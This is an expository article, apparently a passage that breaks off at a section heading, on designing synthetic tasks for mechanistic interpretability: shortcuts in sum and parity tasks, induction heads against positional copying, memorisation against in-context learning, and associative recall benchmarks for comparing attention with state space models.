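# Designing synthetic tasks that force the mechanism under study

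## What a synthetic task is meant to isolate, and how it can fail

A synthetic task is a problem whose inputs and correct answers come from a rule a researcher has written. Examples include adding numbers modulo 64 and reporting whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, train small networks on such tasks or give the tasks to existing networks. They usually design the task to make the network carry out one particular internal procedure, the intended mechanism, where they can find and study it.

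It is hard to isolate a mechanism using natural text. Someone who studies how a language model completes a sentence about Paris cannot list everything in the model's training data or write down the rule that makes a completion correct. With a synthetic task, the program that generates the inputs also computes the right answer to each one. It can also produce unlimited new examples, so the network need never see the same one twice and gains little by memorising. The network can be small, often two layers, which leaves few enough parts for a person to examine them all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. All three are easier when the network is small and there is a known rule to test against.

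Synthetic tasks also let researchers control how often characters and patterns occur. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) offers a "clean room" of random eight-character strings drawn from 36 letters and digits, in which no character or pattern is more common than chance predicts.

In one synthetic task, each target string has K input strings that lead to it, and each input leads to one target. Predicting the target from the input has one right answer, but predicting the input from the target has K equally good ones, so the lowest achievable loss in that direction is known to be log K before training starts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) applies the same control to arithmetic modulo 23 by keeping the task, network and training procedure fixed and changing only the mix of easy and hard expressions. Any change in the learning curve therefore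 comes from the mix.

The researcher controls the questions in a synthetic task, but not the method the network learns during training to answer them.

### Inside a transformer, and two ways to examine it

Most networks in this field are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and symbols such as digits in a synthetic task. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. After any layer, the stream equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can examine what a single component added.

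Each layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron transforms each position separately, and attention moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies into the stream. Keys depend on the stream's contents, so a head can select a token by its identity, its position, or both. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

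The numbers that a network computes on a given input are its activations. One of the two main ways researchers examine them is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen quantity from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftover information that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may also compute the quantity itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

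An interchange intervention directly tests whether a network uses an intermediate result. The researcher replaces an activation with the one the same network computed on a different input, and observes the output. Suppose two networks report the parity of three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Network A first finds the parity of bits one and two, then brings in bit three. Network B first finds the parity of bits two and three, then brings in bit one. Both are right on all eight possible inputs, so their outputs alone can't distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. Suppose each network runs on 1, 0, 1, with its intermediate result replaced by the one from 1, 1, 0. Both inputs have parity 0. In network A, the intermediate result changes from 1 to 0, and the output flips to 1. In network B, the intermediate result stays 1, so the output remains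 0.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A good score on a synthetic task can stand behind any of these claims:

- The network gives the right answers on the training distribution, that is, on inputs as the generator produces them, with the same probabilities.
- The network gives the right answers on every valid input of the task.
- The network gets its answers by the intended mechanism.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it, and none implies the next. A network that carries out the intended mechanism without error answers every valid input correctly, but a network using a different mechanism could do so too.

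In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) examine the gap between the training distribution and all valid inputs. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller.

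Rules based on shape, location and pixel count all give the right answer on every test picture of this sort, so more such pictures would not have helped. To separate the rules, the test needs a discriminating input, which is one where the intended mechanism and some other solution give different answers, such as a star at the top left.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. Some possible rules fit the training data, fewer also pass a test drawn from the same distribution, and fewer still work when the distribution changes. They call a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails the changed one a shortcut. The definition can be tighter for a synthetic task because the set of valid inputs is known. There, a shortcut is a procedure, different from the intended one, that gives the right answers on the training distribution but not on all valid inputs.

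Even perfect answers do not show which mechanism a model used. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People might do this with ordinary carrying. The network instead got correct answers with a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood the method only afterwards. An interpretability study that assumed carrying would have looked for a mechanism the network did not use.

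*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact version of the problem. It pairs a recurrent network of four noisy parity units, whose signals loop back, with a chain whose signals only run forward. At the moment the output appears, the two respond to inputs identically, so no number of trials of that kind can tell them apart, though recording an interior unit can. The paper also proves that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has such a forward-only counterpart.

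A rival solution is any procedure other than the intended one that scores well on the task. The term is broader than "shortcut" because it includes procedures that are correct on every input. The Fourier method, for example, is a rival to carrying but not a shortcut. Researchers can detect a shortcut from the network's outputs once they find an input on which it and the intended procedure give different answers. No such input exists for a rival that is always correct, so detecting it requires evidence from inside the network.

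### Common shortcuts

Many of the shortcuts that researchers have found in synthetic tasks rely on one of three cues:

- A positional shortcut uses where a token stands rather than what it is. If the answer is always the third item in a list, the network can copy the third item without reading the question.
- A frequency shortcut uses how often items occur, or occur together, in the data. If "car" usually appears with "red", the network can answer "red" to any question about a car's colour, whatever the passage states.
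- A lexical shortcut uses the mere presence or overlap of particular words or tokens. A network can judge that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat" because the words are the same.

A network may not use a shortcut that is present in its training data, so finding a possible shortcut is a reason to test whether the network uses it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reviews the evidence from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on this task do break down on tests where simple heuristics fail. But Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models with access to cues in one of the two sentences did not necessarily rely on them when given both sentences. Whether a network can use a shortcut also depends on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network,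 which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used the location shortcut in the stars and moons example.

### A sum that needs only two tokens

Some shortcuts use none of these cues and arise from the task's algebra. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) describes a result lost to one of these shortcuts. Dong wanted to know how long a network takes to acquire an ability that needs several parts at once. The theory was that all the missing parts must arise together in a single chance event, so each additional part multiplies the waiting time. To test it, Dong needed a task with an adjustable number of parts.

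In the first task chosen, two-layer transformers read sequences of 64 tokens, each with one of 64 values. A random process generated the tokens, but with a fixed probability the generator replaced a token with the sum, modulo 64, of the K tokens immediately before it. The intended mechanism fetches those K tokens and adds them, so K is the number of parts.

Suppose K is 3 and two neighbouring tokens are both sums. Then, modulo 64:

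x(t) = x(t−1) + x(t−2) + x(t−3)

x(t−1) = x(t−2) + x(t−3) + x(t−4)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared terms and leaves x(t) = 2x(t−1) − x(t−4). For any K the same step gives:

x(t) = 2x(t−1) − x(t−1−K)

The shortcut computes the next token from two earlier tokens instead of K. For example, with K = 3, the tokens 10, 20, 30 are followed by their sum, 60. The next sum is 20 + 30 + 60 = 110, which is 46 modulo 64. The shortcut gets the same result from 60 and 10 alone, since 2 × 60 − 10 = 110. It uses fewer tokens than the full sum whenever K is at least 3. At K = 2, both methods use two tokens.

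The shortcut works only if the previous token was itself a sum. If the 60 is replaced with a 5, the right answer becomes 20 + 30 + 5 = 55, but the shortcut gives 2 × 5 − 10 = 0. In general, the shortcut's error is exactly the difference between the previous token and the sum that would have been correct in its position. A sum that follows an ordinary token therefore distinguishes the shortcut from the real computation, unless that token happens to equal the correct sum for its position.

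Dong's original score measured accuracy only on sequences in which the rule applied at every position, where the shortcut and the sum always agree. The training sequences did include inputs on which the two disagree, so training penalized the shortcut somewhat, but the networks still learned it.

The first sign of trouble was a strange timing. Networks reached 50% accuracy sooner at K = 4 than at K = 3, after 1,138 steps against 1,725, although the theory required the harder task to take longer. Dong first suspected that the networks were pausing at a partial sum on the way, and tracked every partial sum during training. None of eight runs showed such a pause. Dong then scored the networks separately on sums that followed an ordinary token, and compared that accuracy with their accuracy where the shortcut holds. The replication, extended to K = 6, gave these figures:

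| K | Steps to 50% accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails, as a fraction of accuracy where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1,738 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1,175 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 938 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 962 | 0.03 |

At K = 2 the networks had learned the sum. At K = 4 their accuracy on the discriminating inputs was 0.015, no better than the 0.016 expected from random guessing. At K = 3 it was 0.060, so those networks may have retained some trace of a better method. Low accuracy on these inputs shows only that the networks were not computing the sum. Testing whether they used the recurrence would require counting how often their wrong answers match the ones it predicts. The training times do support the recurrence. A two-token method should take about as long to learn at K = 6 as at K = 4, and it did, whereas the original theory predicted about 300,000 steps for K = 6.

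Dong withdrew the results for K = 3 and above as measurements of how much an extra part adds to learning time. The withdrawn estimate was the ratio of 1,738 to 300 steps, about 5.8, which compares the time to learn a shortcut with the time to learn a real sum. Dong kept the findings about the shape of the waiting times but no longer tied them to a number of parts. The withdrawal is not quite complete, because a later section of the paper still presents the 5.8 figure alongside the result from the task that replaced the sum.

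### Parity, and what a proof can rule out

The replacement asks for parity. The network reads random bits, and at certain points a query token asks for the parity of K particular bits among the most recent ones. The other bits in that window are distractors. Dong could prove that a network gains nothing by reading only some of the K bits:

1. Leave out any one relevant bit b. The answer is then the parity of the remaining relevant bits, flipped if b is 1 and unchanged if b is 0.
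2. Since b is a fair coin flip, independent of all the other bits, the answer is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, whatever those bits are.

Every strict subset of the relevant bits is independent of the answer, so a network that ignores even one relevant bit can do no better than chance. In this task, an extra part multiplied the learning time by at least 11, and Dong now relies on that figure.

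The problem with the first task was that its tokens were neither independent nor uniformly random, and the generator wrote each sum back into the sequence, where it became part of the next sum. Addition itself was not the problem, since Dong proves the same property for sums modulo any number, provided the tokens meet both conditions. The parity task spaces its queries so far apart that no window contains an earlier answer, so there are no neighbouring equations to subtract.

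By Dong's count this was the third such shortcut. In an earlier task the intended combination of tokens had collapsed into copying a single token, and in another, built around a look-up table, networks had exploited repeating cycles. Dong draws three rules for designers:

1. Search for algebraic identities that link the answers at nearby positions, since these produce cheaper solutions.
2. Build a test from inputs on which the shortcut and the intended solution disagree, and report both scores, never just the aggregate.
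3. Prefer designs for which one can prove that no shortcut exists.

The second rule works only against a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Dong thought of one only after the timings had come out wrong and a first explanation had failed. A proof is better in this respect because it covers every method that skips a relevant bit, including methods nobody has thought of.

But the proof establishes only which bits the network must use, not how it combines them. Networks A and B from the three-bit example both use every bit and are always right. If a researcher intended the network to combine the first two bits first, the parity design does not prevent it from learning network B's solution instead, and the researcher can detect this only by intervening inside the network.

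## Copying after a repeated token: position or content

Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier B and predicts C, the token that followed it. The rule works whatever A, B and C are, so a network with such a head can continue a sequence that was absent from its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to use the text in its context without changing its weights. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only transformers, almost all of that ability disappeared. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

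A small network trained on a copying task may not form an induction head, because it can often copy the right token based on its position, or output a memorized answer without copying.

### How two layers make an induction head

In A B C A B, C is the right token to copy because a B stands before it. The residual stream at C starts with no record of that B, so a head in the first layer can't select C for that reason. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, breaks the solution into four steps:

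1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it.
2. The head writes the earlier token's identity into a separate part of the stream. The position that holds C now also holds a record that B came before.
3. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B searches for positions whose record matches B.
4. The head copies the token it finds there, C, and the network predicts it.

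Olsson and colleagues tested whether one-layer transformers fail to develop in-context learning because each position lacks a record of the token before it. They blended each position's key with the key of the previous position, a change they call smeared keys. With this change, one-layer networks developed in-context learning, and deeper networks developed it earlier in training.

Even the intended mechanism uses position, since step 1 always attends one position back. An induction head is content-based because of the matching in step 3.

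### A task whose answer is always in the middle

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied when training produces an induction head rather than a positional shortcut. In their task, a trigger token appears twice among random filler tokens. The network must output the token that followed the trigger the first time.

In the training sequences, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3, which puts the answer at (T + 1)/2. A network can find the answer from the second trigger's position alone.

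Here is a sequence with ℓ = 4, where # is the trigger:

k m p r # b c d e f #

The second trigger is at position 11, and the answer, b, is at position 6. An induction head and the midpoint rule both output b. Now suppose the first trigger and its answer move two places to the left:

k m # b p r c d e f #

The gaps are now 2 and 6, and T is still 11. An induction head still outputs b, which is at position 4. The midpoint rule still selects position 6, so it outputs r.

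Sequences with unequal gaps are valid inputs but never occur in training. Both mechanisms get every training sequence right, so no training example penalizes the shortcut, unlike in Dong's sum task, where some did. Which mechanism the network learns depends on which one training strengthens faster.

### Why varied gaps favour content

Training on a sequence with gap ℓ strengthens two associations. One links the second trigger's position to the answer's position, and the other links a trigger to any token that comes just after the same trigger.

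The positional link differs for each gap length. It runs from position 11 to position 6 when ℓ is 4, and from 13 to 7 when ℓ is 5. Mixing gap lengths therefore splits training among many positional links, while every sequence still strengthens the content link.

Longer sequences strengthen both links less. An untrained network spreads its attention evenly over all T tokens, so each token's share shrinks roughly as 1/ℓ. If q(ℓ) is the probability of gap length ℓ in training, the strongest positional link has a strength of about the largest q(ℓ)/ℓ. The content link has a strength of about the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gap lengths. Kawata and colleagues call the first divided by the second the max-sum ratio:

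R = largest q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of all q(ℓ)/ℓ

When all the gap lengths are equally likely, the probabilities cancel:

| Gap lengths in training | Calculation | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 only | (1/4) ÷ (1/4) | 1 |
| 4 to 7 | (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) | 0.33 |
| 40 to 43 | (1/40) ÷ (1/40 + 1/41 + 1/42 + 1/43) | 0.26 |

A low ratio favours the induction head. Four long gaps give a lower ratio than four short ones because the terms for long gaps are nearly equal, so no single positional link stands out. But with only four gap lengths, the ratio cannot fall below 1/4.

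The number of triggers matters too. If there are ten possible triggers, the network has to learn a separate content link for each one, and each link is trained on only a tenth of the sequences. The positional links are the same whichever trigger appears, so every sequence trains them.

Kawata and colleagues prove there are two thresholds, both of order 1 over the number of triggers. If the max-sum ratio is below the lower threshold, the trained network is right on every pair of gap lengths that fits in its context. If the ratio is above the upper threshold, the network fails on at least one such pair. The theorem doesn't cover ratios in between. It also doesn't give the constants, so a designer can't use it to determine whether 0.33 is low enough for a task with two triggers.

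The proof relies on several simplifications:

- The network has one attention layer, with a single matrix in place of separate key and query matrices.
- The input at each position already includes the identity of the previous token.
- Training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix, followed by one on the key-query matrix.

The second simplification is the most important for studying induction heads. It supplies the record that a previous-token head would otherwise have to write, so the network only has to learn the matching. In an ordinary transformer, the content route needs two heads that work together, and the theorem doesn't show how much needing both heads favors the shortcut.

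The ratio is still useful for choosing training data. To bring it down to 0.1 with equally likely gap lengths, a designer would need lengths from 1 to 12,367, or only from 10 to 26. Longer sequences take more compute to process, since the compute for attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues show that reaching a ratio of 1/n takes the least compute when gap lengths run from 1 to n and each length's probability is proportional to the length, which makes q(ℓ)/ℓ the same for every length.

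### Experiments beyond the theorem

Kawata and colleagues first trained the one-layer network from the theorem. With two triggers and a gap of 3 in every sequence, it formed a strong link from position 9 to position 5, the midpoint, and only a weak content link. With gaps from 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and more spread out, and the content link dominated. Accuracy on unequal gaps generally rose as the range of training gaps widened. With more triggers, the network needed a wider range.

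They also counted how often the network output the token at the midpoint when the gaps were unequal. This count is direct evidence for the shortcut, and Dong's sum task has no evidence of this kind. In a second kind of error, the network output the token at the position where the answer would be for the shortest training gap, regardless of where the second trigger was. The theory also predicts this error, because the shortest gap gives the strongest positional link. Both counts include some cases in which the shortcut happened to pick the correct token.

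The more realistic test used a three-layer transformer with separate key and query matrices and multi-layer perceptrons. All the parameters were trained together with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and the input did not include the previous token's identity. Again, more varied gaps brought higher accuracy on unequal gaps and fewer positional errors, though the change was more gradual. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from the simplifications alone. But the test sequences were no longer than the training sequences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks could copy over greater distances.

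High accuracy on unequal gaps rules out the midpoint rule, but it doesn't establish that the network matches tokens. The triggers come from a fixed list, filler tokens are never triggers, and each sequence contains only one kind of trigger. A network could therefore learn the list and copy whatever follows the first trigger it finds, without comparing that trigger with the current token. This strategy gives the right answer on every valid input. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, warn that a network trained with a fixed set of matching tokens can memorise the set and form a copying circuit that works only for its members. The three-layer experiment had just one trigger, so it can't rule this out. One remedy would be to add a distractor to each sequence, consisting of a different trigger followed by a different token.

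### Copying from a fixed distance

A network can also copy by distance. One small transformer learned to do this on 24-letter strings, each made of a random six-letter block repeated four times. The transformer had one layer with smeared keys, so it could have formed an induction head. Instead, two of its four heads copied the letter five places before the current one, which in these strings always matches the next letter.

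A two-layer transformer trained on the same strings had a similar average loss to the one-layer network (1.40 against 1.24) but behaved differently on new strings. After XYZRSTABCDEF, which has no repeats, the two-layer network strongly favoured going back to XYZRST (loss 0.73) over repeating ABCDEF (6.42). The one-layer network slightly favoured ABCDEF (0.73) over XYZRST (0.99). Both networks had also learned a frequency shortcut, that a letter almost never follows itself, so they did badly on valid but rare blocks such as AABBCC, where the loss was 2.31.

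In language models trained on ordinary text, the main worry is memorised word sequences. A model that continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat" may be copying, or it may have been trained on many examples of "cat sat". Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises the predicted probability of that token. Random tokens have no familiar continuation, so a head can't score well by attending to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next in ordinary text.

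Using random tokens prevents a model from relying on memorised sequences, but it can still rely on a fixed distance. If the repeated block is always 50 tokens long, a head that always attends 49 positions back will find the right token to copy without matching content. Varying the block's length between sequences prevents this.

The control also detects only one way of copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes transformers with an extra component built for copying. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads outside that component, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but they copied better. A low count of induction heads therefore doesn't show that a model copies badly.

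For some inputs, a model should copy by position. In a long run of identical letters, every earlier letter matches the current one, so matching doesn't determine how much of the run is left to copy. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading language models copy random strings almost perfectly but often run past the end of long repeated strings or stop too soon.

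Guo and colleagues designed a transformer that tracks each token's distance from a marker at the start of the string. It stores only the remainders after dividing the distance by several small primes. With 5 and 7, for example, the remainders 2 and 5 identify 12 among all the numbers from 0 to 34. The trained networks copied almost perfectly up to length 5,005, the product of their primes, and accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it, even on random strings. Copying by matching would not explain a drop at that particular length, so the drop is good evidence that these networks used position.

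### Memorised labels

A network can also answer without copying. Suppose it reads a series of pictures, each followed by a label, and must then label one more picture. If the series includes another picture of the same kind, the network can copy its label. If each kind of picture has kept the same label throughout training, the network can instead recall the label from its weights. Researchers call this in-weights learning.

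Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied what determines which of the two occurs. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight labelled drawings followed by a query. Each character, or class, kept the same label throughout training. In some sequences, called bursty, the query's class appeared three times among the eight drawings. A second class also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label.

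Since both routes give the right answer on bursty sequences, Chan and colleagues tested them separately. The test of in-context learning used two characters that the network had never seen, with four drawings of each and newly assigned labels, so the network could learn the labels only from the examples in the sequence. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the examples, so the network could not copy the correct label from them.

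Three properties of the training data had a large effect:

- Number of classes: going from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Adding rotated and flipped characters, for 12,800 classes in all, pushed both trends further.
- Clustering: a larger share of bursty sequences had the same two effects. In-context learning needed both clustering and a large number of classes.
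- Frequency: when all classes were equally common and there were many of them, the network learned only from context. When a few were very common, it memorised those and lost in-context learning. In between, with each class's frequency proportional to 1 over its rank, it did both, memorising the ten most common classes but none of the rare ones.

Reddy found the same pattern in a much smaller network, with two attention layers followed by a classifier, using random vectors instead of drawings. Reddy started the sequences at random positions to discourage positional shortcuts, and made every label in a sequence appear equally often. Reddy suggests that whichever of memorisation and learning from context first brings the loss close to zero leaves little for the other to improve. More classes slow memorisation, and more examples of the query's class speed up learning from context.

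Before the networks learned to use the context properly, they also went through a stage of guessing any label from the sequence. Each sequence contained only 8 of the 32 labels, so this raised accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Reddy removed this strategy by using just 8 labels and including each one once in every sequence. Only two of six networks then learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The guessing stage had apparently helped the classifier learn to tell the labels apart before the induction head formed. Removing a rival solution can therefore make the intended mechanism harder to learn.

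The outcome can also change during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning can appear and then fade. More classes or moderately unequal class frequencies delayed the fading. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reproduces the effect in a simpler task by reusing 16 fixed ways of assigning labels. The network first used the examples, then gradually switched to memorised assignments. Reddy saw no fading, and suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise their training data when it is limited. A researcher who examines a network at only one point in training may therefore find a mechanism that later disappears.

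Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the competing mechanisms inside the network. Their sequences came from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A network can estimate those probabilities by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or it can identify which of the K chains generated the sequence and recall that chain's table.

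When K was below about 94, the networks memorised the tables. Above that, they formed an induction head and could predict chains they had never seen. But for K between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 or so, they would switch to memorising if trained for long enough.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between memorising the chains and learning the induction head. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, the threshold rose tenfold. Close to the threshold, the data allowed either mechanism, and networks trained on the same set of chains learned one or the other depending on their random starting point.

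In a network with an induction head, the second attention layer focuses on the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In a memorising network, it averages over the whole sequence to form a summary that identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this with an interchange intervention. When they replaced the summary from one chain's sequence with one from another's, the network began to predict according to the second chain's table.

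### Removing the routes through memory

The simplest fix is to assign new labels in every sequence, so that memorising them doesn't help. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses both versions of the Omniglot task to compare ordinary transformers with ones that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. With fixed labels, the results suggest that both changes favour learning from context. With new labels, the network can get the answer only from context, so this version can show when and how reliably it learns to use context, but not whether it would use context rather than memory if both were available.

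Gonon and colleagues designed a task that rules out a positional solution as well. It is a continuous relative of associative recall, in which a network looks up the item paired with a given key. The context is a series of random vectors. The query is a noisy, transformed version of a randomly chosen context vector, and the network must predict a transformed version of the next vector in the series. Each sequence uses new vectors, so the network can't memorise pairs. The match can be anywhere in the context, and all the context vectors come from the same distribution, so the network can identify the match only by its relation to the query.

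Gonon and colleagues trained networks of two standard designs, with 2 to 32 layers. In some settings the networks failed to learn the task, but every network that solved it had strong previous-token and induction heads, which appeared just as the loss fell. They then froze the attention layers of one trained network and retrained only its input and output layers on Omniglot. The network learned the new task quickly, which suggests the heads were not specific to the random vectors.

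A transformer could also solve the task with a different copying mechanism. If the residual stream records each token's position, one head could find the matching vector and copy its position, and a later head could attend to the next position. This would give the right answer on every input without a previous-token head. Gonon and colleagues prove results about how training sharpens the matching in a simplified attention model, but they don't prove that a full transformer must use a previous-token head. Their evidence for that head is the attention patterns they measured in the networks they trained.

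## Associative recall: comparing architectures by a lookup task

In an associative recall task, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must then give the value paired with one of the keys. For example, after A 2 C 3 F 9, the query C should give 3. The pairs are new in every sequence, and the intended mechanism is to look up the matching key by its content, as an induction head does.

Researchers use the task mostly to compare attention with more efficient designs. Attention keeps every earlier token available, which takes a lot of memory and compute on long texts. A state space model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. This is faster, but the state can lose details. A recall task tests whether the state still holds the pair needed to answer the query.

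Such tasks also let designers try out architectures much faster than full training runs would, as Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrievit*. The risk is that a design scores well without looking anything up by content, and its designers conclude that it can replace attention. Researchers have had to fix the task several times for roughly this reason.

### Copying by counting

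A basic state space model updates its state h with each new input x, and computes its output y from the state:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

The parameters A, B and C are learned in training, and in the earlier models they then stay the same at every position. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and each input's weight depends only on how long ago it came. Such a filter is time-invariant, and it can't weight a token differently because of what the token is.

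In the copying task, an older memory test, a network must repeat some tokens after a constant delay. If the delay is ten steps, a filter with a weight of 1 on the input ten steps back and 0 on all others solves the task perfectly, so the network only has to count steps.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used a version of the copying task called selective copying, which other researchers had introduced in 2019 as the denoising task. It scatters the tokens to be copied at random among fillers. For example, the network must output "a b c" for both "a . . b . c . ." and ". a b . . . c .", where the dots are fillers. No fixed set of delays produces that output for both inputs.

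Gu and Dao's own architecture, Mamba, computes parts of the update from the current token. In the simplest case, the update becomes:

h(t) = (1 − g) h(t−1) + g x(t)

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. If g is near 0 for fillers, they leave the state unchanged, however many there are. Gu and Dao call this selection, and they tested it separately from gating, the multiplication of two signals at the same position, which some researchers had credited with the same ability. They put different sequence layers into the same surrounding architectures and measured accuracy on selective copying:

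| Surrounding architecture | Fixed update | Fixed long filter (Hyena) | Token-dependent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.3% | not reported | 97.0% |
| H3 (gated) | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba (gated) | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

Gating improved results with the fixed update, but only selection solved the task. A gate acts on one position at a time, so it can't change how far a filter carries information.

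### One query and ten symbols

Unlike selective copying, which requires a network to tell tokens from fillers, associative recall requires it to match one token with another. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested two-layer networks on sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10, with a single query at the end. Attention scored 100%, and two existing state space models scored 86% and 78%, compared with 25% for guessing.

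Fu and colleagues then designed a layer for the task, H3. They describe how it could handle one pair, a followed by 3:

1. A first state space model shifts its contents by one place, so that the previous token is available at each position.
2. A multiplication lets the current token through only if the previous token was a. The 3 passes.
3. A second state space model stores the 3 and keeps outputting it.
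4. A second multiplication lets that output through only when the current token is a.

H3 scored 99.8% on the associative recall task. On ordinary web text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.9 for an older state space model. The progress on recall apparently carried over to language.

The steps above handle one key. The simplest extension gives each further key its own store, which is practical with only ten symbols. In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), larger vocabularies lowered the accuracy of Hyena, a design built on long filters and gates. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, it had 100% accuracy with 10 or 20 symbols, 98% with 30 and 85% with 40. The paper also reports that a single Hyena layer could completely solve a recall task with 40 symbols, but leaves explaining how it did so to future work.

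### Many queries at varying distances

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that the success on recall was misleading. They trained 17 language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on the same text, and the designs with gates and filters still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. To find where the gap arose, they picked out the tokens that a model could predict by recall, such as "Rice" after "Tim" in a passage that has already mentioned "Tim Rice". They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in training, since a model could have memorised those.

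These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model 20 times its size, with a perplexity of 2.41 compared with 3.43. Yet Hyena and H3 had solved the synthetic recall task almost perfectly.

Arora and colleagues identified three differences between that task and real text. The task had one query per sequence, always at the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols, which is smaller than the width of the network. Their replacement, multi-query associative recall, asks several questions in one sequence:

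A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The value for A is nine places before its query, the value for C seven, and the value for B fifteen. A network with fixed filters has to cover all these distances at once, whereas attention compares the query with every key regardless of position.

With 8,192 vocabulary items and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, two-layer attention networks of width 64 solved the new task at every length. The networks with gates and filters rose above 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the sequence. This makes them a poor substitute for attention on long texts, a weakness the old task was too small to reveal. Their solutions to the old task were alternatives to attention's method rather than shortcuts, but they required too much width once the task grew.

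The best evidence that the new task captures something in real language comes from an intervention on the language models. Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a 354-million-parameter model built from gates and filters, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the 1.98 of a full attention model. When they applied attention at randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity did not improve (6.17).

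Architecture designers now widely use the multi-query task. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) uses a version of it, among other small tasks, to choose between architectures. But which architecture does best depends on what it has to retrieve. Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared models of about 150 million parameters on two lookup tasks. When the models had to find a pair of tokens and output the three tokens after it, hybrids of attention and state space layers learned from the least data, about a tenth of what pure state space models needed. When the models had to output the position of a token, transformers did best.

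### Restoring the key, the value or the query

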